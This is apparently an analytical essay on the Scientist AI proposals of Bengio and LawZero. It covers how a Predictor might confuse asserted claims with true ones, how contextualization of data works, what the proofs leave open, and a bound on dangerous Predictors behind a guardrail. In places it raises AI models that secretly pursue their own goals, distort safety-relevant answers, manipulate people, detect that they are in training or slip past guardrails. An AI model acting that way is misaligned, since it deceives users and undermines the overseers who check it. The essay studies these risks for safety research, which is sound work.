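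Whether more variety lowers accuracy seems to depend on the starting model. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that variety kept declining without a KL penalty. The penalty preserved some variety but lowered accuracy on the training problems. It could still improve results on new problems when the starting model was capable, but it held back learning when the model was weak. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* describes earlier work with both outcomes. In one case, models trained with losses closer to forward KL covered more of the valid answers but produced fewer valid ones overall. In another, replacing reverse KL improved both the first answer and the chance that at least one of several answers was correct.

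In most of these studies, variety means different ways of reaching one correct answer. With compound C, the minority hypothesis leads to a different answer, "not safe", and the sampler should give it probability 1/6 because the evidence does not settle whether the compound is safe. A model could score well on variety by producing ten original arguments that the compound is safe, while giving the minority hypothesis no probability.

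### Beliefs inferred from actions

*Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (Chen, Cova and colleagues, 2026) uses yes-or-no statements as hidden variables instead of free text. The data come from surveys of people who lived through major wildfires, including the Kincade and Marshall fires. At each step a person receives information and then acts, such as by waiting, seeking more information or leaving. The model infers six beliefs behind the action, such as "my home is in danger".

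Its world model has two parts. One predicts a person's current beliefs from their previous beliefs and the new information, and the other predicts the action from the beliefs. A fixed language model converts the text into numbers for both parts. Beliefs can reinforce or weaken each other, but six beliefs have only 64 combinations, so the program can add up their probabilities exactly. Chen and colleagues found that this remained practical for up to 15 beliefs, or about 33,000 combinations.

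A sampler infers the beliefs from the information and the person's action. It trains together with the world model on the evidence lower bound, with the action as the observation and the first part of the world model as the prior. The inputs are real observations without belief labels. Given its inputs, the sampler treats the six beliefs as independent, the restriction that earlier led reverse KL to drop a minority hypothesis. The finished system predicts with the world model alone, but training could still have shaped that model to suit the sampler.

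Across six language models, the method correctly predicted the final decision on whether to evacuate 87% to 96% of the time. With the smallest Qwen model, it correctly predicted intermediate actions 84% of the time, compared with 68% for the best of the other methods. Its beliefs also matched people's survey answers more closely on most of the six questions, although the model was not trained on those answers.

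When Chen and colleagues removed the links between beliefs from the world model, it still ranked people about as well on each belief, but it was much worse at recovering which beliefs tend to occur together. Checking each hidden variable separately would miss this error, as it would with the forward KL sampler in the two-report example.

Chen and colleagues also had to deal with hidden variables whose meanings the data do not fix. A model in which 1 means "my home is in danger" fits the actions exactly as well as one in which 1 means the opposite. They fixed the meanings by tying each variable to the language model's representations of "yes" and "no". A truth variable learned from text would have the same ambiguity. Using a language model to resolve the ambiguity is reasonable for beliefs, since people's words are good evidence of what they think, but for truth it could bring back the assumptions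 about honesty that the variable is supposed to test.

A belief variable and a truth variable can differ even when their wording is identical. Someone who wrongly thinks that a fire is approaching will leave as quickly as someone who is right. The action is evidence of the belief, but it is evidence about the fire only to the extent that people's beliefs are accurate. The design includes a variable for the actual state of the surroundings, but the trained model never infers it. When the program simulates what happens next, a language model writes a description of the new state.

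In testimony, the truth affects what the source believes, which affects what the source asserts. Suppose source A's statement makes it 95% likely that source A believes compound C is safe. If such beliefs are right 80% of the time, and 30% of the claims that source A doubts are true, the probability that the compound is safe is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.3, or about 0.78. A belief variable can distinguish a lie from a sincere statement, but the model also needs a truth variable to distinguish a sincere mistake from a correct statement.

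A test for the assertion-truth shortcut needs one variable for whether a claim is true and another for whether somebody asserted it, and none of these experiments gives a language model both. A program can check the answers to the arithmetic and proof tasks, but those tasks have no sources who might be wrong. In the wildfire surveys, the model never estimates whether the people surveyed are wrong. The Scientist AI researchers plan to compare plain factual wording with wording that reports an assertion.

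## The Scientist AI proposals and the premises they rest on

The Scientist AI designs would have the two separate variables that the experiments lacked, one for whether a claim is true and one for whether somebody asserted it. Neither of the two main papers reports a trained system, so for now the case for the designs rests on argument and is only as convincing as its premises. The design also changed between 2025 and 2026 in a way that makes it harder to tell where a mistake about truth would come from.

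### What more computation can fix

The 2025 design has a world model, which generates causal theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which is the sampler and answers questions by averaging over those theories. Each draw from the world model is a piece of a theory, made up of statements, their truth values and the causal links between them.

Bengio and colleagues write that the world model learns from observed data, while the inference machine can "in principle" be trained on synthetic data from the world model alone. They also allow training the inference machine on real data, for example through text completion. Text completion makes observed text the training target, so it would teach the inference machine what people write, and the assertion-truth shortcut could come back through the sampler.

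They argue that with synthetic data alone, the inference machine's accuracy is "only limited by computation, not by data". A network that imitates documents eventually runs out of them, but a world model can keep generating examples for as long as the developers can pay for them. A loss such as trajectory balance reaches zero only at the posterior, so a larger network and a longer run should keep bringing the sampler closer to it. This assumes that training finds every important explanation and that the sampler does not distort the choice of theories. The 2025 paper discusses both difficulties.

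The claim concerns how close the sampler is to the posterior. Suppose the sampler assigns "compound C is safe" a probability of 0.90, the world model assigns it 0.83, and laboratory tests would show that only a third of such statements are true. More computation can move the sampler from 0.90 to 0.83, but moving the world model from 0.83 to 0.33 requires evidence.

Bengio and colleagues expect the world model to need fairly little evidence, because the data only has to identify the leading theories, and a good theory can be short. They point out that Wikipedia is small compared with the data used to train language models. Their expectation is reasonable for theories that make different predictions about the data. But the reliable, mixed and unreliable worlds that could have produced one source's record can all be described by short theories, and no amount of that source's text can distinguish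 between them.

The result then depends on the prior, which favors short theories. In the 2025 design, each extra bit of description halves a theory's prior probability, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. Bengio and colleagues use this figure to argue that theories with hidden agendas will end up less probable than honest ones. But the same penalty applies to a theory in which the *sources* have hidden agendas. Describing the reliable world takes one number, the share of claims that are true, while the mixed world also requires the rate at which the source asserts false claims. If this second number takes ten bits to describe, averaging over the two worlds gives an asserted claim a 0.9998 probability of being true.

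A single disagreement between sources would rule out the reliable world and correct this. The prior is most harmful when the sources all agree, for instance because they copied the same handbook.

The conditions in a question must also have nonzero probability under the world model. In the compound C example, a careful source never asserts a false claim. Suppose someone asks how likely it is that a lab report is forged, given that source A is careful, that A called the compound safe, and that the compound is unsafe. The world model gives this combination of conditions zero probability, so the conditional probability is zero divided by zero, and every answer has the same loss. Bengio and colleagues worry that a hidden agent could choose among these answers to influence people, so they would exclude questions with inconsistent conditions.

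They also say it is an open question whether the Bayesian approach is neutral enough about which theories to consider. They add that researchers had tried these inference methods only on theories that came from particular domains and were short enough for a network much smaller than the leading language models to generate.

### From a world model to a Predictor

In the July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a single network, the Predictor, in place of the separate world model and inference machine. It takes a context x and a statement y, and its answer Q(y | x) should match

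P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

x and y are statements that can be true or false. P_0 is a prior over causal models of the world, D_n is a dataset of n records, and P_n is the posterior after conditioning on D_n.

*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes the world model as implicit in this network, which it calls the estimator. A second component draws out fragments of the world model by generating causal claims for the estimator to evaluate. The researchers still hope to give the system a full causal world model eventually.

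This complicates the question of whether the risk passes to the world model. Developers could look up a separate world model's assumption that 20% of sources are indiscriminate, freeze the model and train a sampler on it. With a single Predictor, the posterior P_n is still mathematically well defined, but developers have no copy of it to inspect. They have to query the network for the share of indiscriminate sources, and the answer may contain the same approximation errors they are trying to find.

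The Predictor would also train from scratch instead of starting from a language model. Bengio and colleagues say experiments that start from a language model could still provide evidence about the approach.

### Deciding what to record as fact

Before training, a process called contextualization sorts the data into facts and communication acts, which are records that someone said something. Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate its purpose by imagining an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". After contextualization, each copy records that someone made the claim, and is mostly informative about the people who make it.

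Contextualization does not settle how much those records count as evidence, so the Predictor still has to infer which sources copied others. If ten sources say that compound C is safe but nine of them copied the first, the probability that the claim is false should stay at one in six. If the Predictor wrongly treats all ten as independent, that probability falls to about one in ten million.

The 2026 paper gives requirements for contextualization but no algorithm, and some ordinary cases look hard. For example, a document may contain a laboratory's report that compound C passed a toxicity test. If an algorithm recorded the result as a measurement, a forged report would be treated as a fact. If it recorded only that the laboratory reported the result, few measurements other than the developers' own would count as facts. The paper defaults to the second option, recording a communication act,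 which is safer but leaves less factual data to learn from.

The published examples aren't fully consistent about where the line between communication acts and factual statements is. Bengio and colleagues treat scientific theories that people communicate as communication acts, yet they give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of factual wording. LawZero includes "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among factual statements. Both statements are true, but neither is a single measurement, a program's output or a mathematical proof, so someone has to decide that the evidence for them is good enough, which means deciding which sources to believe.

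A mistake at this stage would be hard to undo. The formal model conditions on every record being true, so P_n gives each one a probability of 1. If the algorithm mislabels a company's claim that compound C is safe as a measurement, the compound's safety will stay certain under P_n however many laboratories later report otherwise. The error precedes training, so even a perfect Predictor will repeat it. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare and recommend checks on data quality and more frequent abstention. But in a billion records, an error rate of one in 100,000 would put 10,000 false facts into the dataset.

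### The Explainer and the truth variable

A second trained network, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that may help to answer a query. The Predictor then judges them. If the query is whether compound C is safe, the Explainer might propose "source A calls everything safe". The Predictor gives this a probability of 1/3. It gives "compound C is safe" a probability of 0.5 if the proposal is true and 1 if it is false, so the combined answer is

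1/3 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 1 = 0.83

With many statements there are too many combinations to add up, so the system draws truth values from the Predictor and averages the results.

The Explainer selects which statements to consider and the Predictor estimates how likely they are, so a misleading proposal need not produce a misleading answer. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this arrangement to proof systems in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover.

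The Explainer can still leave out the statement that matters. If it never proposes "the two reports share one error", the Predictor has to rely on its immediate answer and gets no training from evaluating that statement. A minority hypothesis can therefore disappear even though the Predictor would have given it a reasonable probability.

One statement is compulsory. Whenever a query involves someone asserting x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among the hidden variables. Bengio and colleagues introduce this rule because most data outside mathematics and science consists of communication acts, so the Predictor would otherwise get little practice with factual wording. With the rule, fitting a record of source A's statement involves the formula

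Q(asserted) = Q(true) Q(asserted | true) + Q(false) Q(asserted | false)

Q(true) appears on the right-hand side, so training on the record also adjusts the Predictor's estimate of whether the claim is true. This would not happen with a model that only predicted source A's words.

The rule guarantees a truth variable but doesn't determine what the network learns about it. The reliable and mixed worlds both satisfy the rule. So does a world in which source A asserts 60% of claims whether or not they are true. In that world, the truth variable has no effect on the text. Choosing among these worlds requires other evidence.

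No equivalent rule exists for motives or copying. The Explainer must generate "source A sells compound C" on its own, while "compound C is safe" is always on the list. Until training is well advanced, this could bias explanations toward the claim being true, because the Explainer proposes the alternatives less often.

### An objective defined by its minimum

The 2026 paper does not commit to a particular training loss. It requires a loss J with

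J(P_n) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every other Predictor Q

This rules out training on users' approval. It also rules out ordinary training on text, because the loss is lowest when the model predicts what people write. LawZero argues that a Predictor trained under this restriction has no incentive to tell people what they want to hear. That removes one reason to agree with a user, but the shortcut can come from the dataset alone.

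Many losses satisfy the requirement, and some may protect minority hypotheses better than others. If J is an average over queries, a serious mistake about a rare kind of text, such as two reports with the same misprint, can add almost nothing to J. The same is true of the sleep objective.

Bengio and colleagues deal with this for one class of queries, those about whether releasing an answer could cause harm. Their safety argument requires J to give these queries at least a minimum total weight. Queries about who copied whom have no such minimum unless they bear on harm.

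### What the paper assumes and what it proves

The argument for an accurate Predictor depends on three main assumptions. One formal result follows from the third.

| Statement | Status | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden facts play a central part in the best explanations of the data | Assumed, with an informal argument | Which hidden facts |
| Factual wording keeps its intended meaning | Assumed, with an informal argument | Claims that nobody can measure |
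| Training brings the Predictor to P_n on the queries it will receive | Assumed | How much computation this takes |
| Confident answers that P_n does not support become rare | Proved from the third assumption | Errors in P_n itself |

The proved result concerns "epistemic caution", with a tolerance ρ. With ρ = 0.1, the Predictor fails if it assigns a statement a probability above 0.95 when P_n assigns it less than 0.9, or below 0.05 when P_n assigns it more than 0.1. The near-shortcut sampler fails this test because it assigns compound C a probability of 0.99 when the posterior is 0.83. In every failure, the Predictor and P_n differ by more than 0.05. The third assumption implies that differences this large become rare as training continues, so failures do too.

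The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption. The definition of J supplies part of that assumption, since the Predictor must approach P_n on every query if training drives J to zero. It is not known whether training can drive J that low. In the grammar experiments of Hu and colleagues, even the best sampler remained 0.32 nats per word from a posterior that a computer could calculate exactly, though the grammar was far simpler than a model of the world.

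The result also does not establish whether P_n is right. If P_n reflects the reliable world, it gives every asserted claim a probability of 1, and a Predictor that does the same is perfectly cautious under this definition. Bengio and colleagues accept that a Predictor may remain overconfident on rare queries.

Two further requirements bear on P_n. The candidates must include a correct causal model, and as the dataset grows, it must reveal everything about the causal model that observable facts could reveal. If source A's claims can be tested, the second requirement amounts to assuming that the dataset eventually includes enough test results to distinguish the three worlds. If nobody can ever observe whether the claims are true, the dataset can meet the requirement with the worlds still tied. The authors class people's thoughts, beliefs and intentions as unobservable.

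### A fact or a consensus

A plausible causal argument supports the first assumption. People's statements usually depend on their beliefs, and their beliefs usually depend on the world. A single hidden fact can therefore explain many scattered statements that would otherwise look like coincidences.

Suppose ten laboratories all report that compound C is safe. A model that treats the reports as ten unrelated coin flips gives this a probability of 1/1,024, which corresponds to 10 bits. Now suppose there is a hidden fact that is true half the time and that each laboratory reports correctly 90% of the time. The probability of ten favorable reports becomes

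0.5 × (0.9^10 + 0.1^10) = 0.17

That is about 2.5 bits. The hidden fact saves 7.5 bits for this compound and again for every other compound the laboratories agree on.

But the calculation comes out the same if the hidden fact is "most toxicologists believe compound C is safe" and each laboratory's report matches that belief 90% of the time. Compression favors a common cause, whether that cause is the original hidden fact or the shared belief. The assumption as written would not exclude the shared belief, because it counts any property of the world other than a communication act as factual, and people's beliefs are such a property.

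The second assumption, that factual wording keeps its meaning, has to separate these cases. Bengio and colleagues rely on "semantic anchoring". The words "compound C is safe" name the hidden variable and also appear in measurements and claims. The variable has to fit all of these, along with translations, paraphrases and the statement's implications. If the variable meant something else, the model would need a longer description to explain why it fits some of the evidence and not the rest.

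This argument gets most of its strength from measurements. If the dataset contains direct measurements of 1,000 compounds and most toxicologists are wrong about 5% of them, a variable that tracks their belief will contradict 50 records. The Predictor could then apply the correct meaning to compounds that nobody has measured. This is fairly convincing for chemistry, but much less so for a question like whether a minister knew about a report before denying it, where the dataset may contain only what people said.

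Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that fluency in a language does not guarantee that a factual variable refers to the right thing. Where anchoring is weak, they want the Predictor to express uncertainty or the system to abstain. This requires the Predictor to give some probability to both the right meaning and the wrong one, but a network that has settled on the wrong meaning would not be uncertain.

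### Tests that could expose a confusion

The 2026 paper proposes several ways to check these assumptions in a real system. The most direct uses minimal pairs, in which one statement presents a claim as fact and the other reports that a source asserted it. Before source A has said anything, "compound C is safe" should get a probability of 0.5 and "source A says compound C is safe" should get 0.6. Once the dataset includes A's statement, the probabilities should be 0.83 and 1. A Predictor that gives both statements the same probability has probably confused the claim with the report of it.

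Other tests would check that the Predictor gives the same answer when a query is paraphrased or translated, and that its answers are consistent when one statement contradicts or entails another. Developers could also read samples from the Explainer, or use factual wording for kinds of claims that appear in the dataset mostly as assertions.

These tests should catch crude failures. Suppose a Predictor has learned how many people would volunteer each statement, and gives "compound C is safe" 0.6 and "compound C is not safe" 0.25. These add up to 0.85 instead of 1, so the contradiction test exposes the problem. But a Predictor that imitates a well-informed expert would pass, because the expert's probabilities add up to 1, stay the same when the statements are translated, and differ from source A's. To separate expert opinion from truth, a test needs claims that most experts got wrong. The dataset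 must contain evidence against the experts' view, and the testers must know the right answer.

LawZero says that its assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way and plan to evaluate each component at increasing scales. LawZero's *Research* page lists three works, none of which reports a trained Scientist AI. Two are the 2025 paper and the overview by Fornasiere and colleagues. The third is an experiment on language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, in which researchers disturbed a model's internal activations at one sentence and asked the model to identify the sentence. The models did so easily, often with perfect accuracy. This result is relevant to whether a model might detect that it is in training, but not to whether a truth variable keeps its meaning.

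### What a human would say

The main objection comes from the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed in 2021. Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe it as the difference between predicting whether someone would say X and predicting whether X is true. A network may contain the information needed to predict whether X is true and still output a prediction of whether someone would say it.

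Factual wording does not obviously prevent this. One Predictor could give the probability that a statement is true, while another gives the probability that a careful, well-informed person would record it as true. The two would nearly always agree on measurements, program outputs and proofs, because careful people recorded those facts. They would disagree where careful people would be mistaken, and if nobody has yet got a case right, the dataset contains no factual record of the right answer.

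The second Predictor may also be easy to learn. Bengio and colleagues (2026) claim that a good Predictor keeps all the information needed for next-word prediction, since one can query it for the probability of each possible next word in a text. A network that can do this already has most of what is needed to imitate a careful person, and it could reuse that ability when answering factual questions.

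At the minimum of J, the Predictor equals P_n, so it cannot substitute a person's opinion where P_n gives a different answer. The Predictor could still imitate opinion for two reasons. Training may stop short of the minimum, in which case the error is in the Predictor. Or P_n may itself give weight to causal models in which the variable named "compound C is safe" behaves like expert opinion, and then even perfect training reproduces the error. This second case is the same transfer of risk that occurs with a separate world model.

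The 2026 paper's reply relies on making the reasoning explicit. The same language names both observed and hidden variables, so one can ask about a hidden fact directly. The Explainer must list the hidden facts it uses, and the Predictor must assign each one a probability that is used in the final answer. A rationale that sounds good but does not support its conclusion would make these probabilities inconsistent, which J penalizes.

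Consistency is a useful check, but a credulous Predictor can pass it. Suppose it estimates that 58.5% of claims are true and 3.6% of sources are indiscriminate. It then predicts that source A will assert 60% of claims, which matches the record. After the assertion, it gives a probability of 0.94 to source A being careful and 0.975 to the compound being safe. These numbers are consistent with each other and with the explanation that source A is probably careful and careful sources are right. Only evidence about how often source A is wrong would show that the correct probability of the compound being safe is 0.83.

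Bengio and colleagues concede that they have not fully solved the problem. The network may contain beliefs that it cannot express as statements, and the Explainer cannot reveal these. They also consider that a process inside the network might pursue its own goal, producing coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety.

For that case they turn to a separate safety argument, which doesn't require a solution to the problem. It concerns "dangerous" Predictors, whose answers would raise the chance of some specified harm too far even after a guardrail has screened them. At any stage of training,

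probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous at any level of loss when training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 conversational turns each, and the guardrail has to miss all 10,000 warning signs. If each miss had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of missing all of them would be 10^−20,000.

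Bengio and colleagues stress that this is an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. But independence would fail badly for the assertion-truth shortcut. A single learned rule, such as "an action is safe if the text says so", could cause all 10,000 misses at once. If one Predictor in a thousand had learned this rule, and every conversation contained such reassurance, the probability of all 10,000 misses would be about one in a thousand. Training could also increase that share, because trusting what people write often helps predict the data. Bengio and colleagues recognize that a systematic failure of meaning could be dangerous, but they argue that it would be rare and that nothing in training directly favors it.

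The theorem also measures danger by P_n's own estimate of the harm. The paper states that the theorem does not settle whether P_n recognizes the relevant hazards. If P_n assigns high probability to a false assurance that compound C is safe, it will estimate little harm from a Predictor that repeats the assurance, so that Predictor will not count as dangerous.
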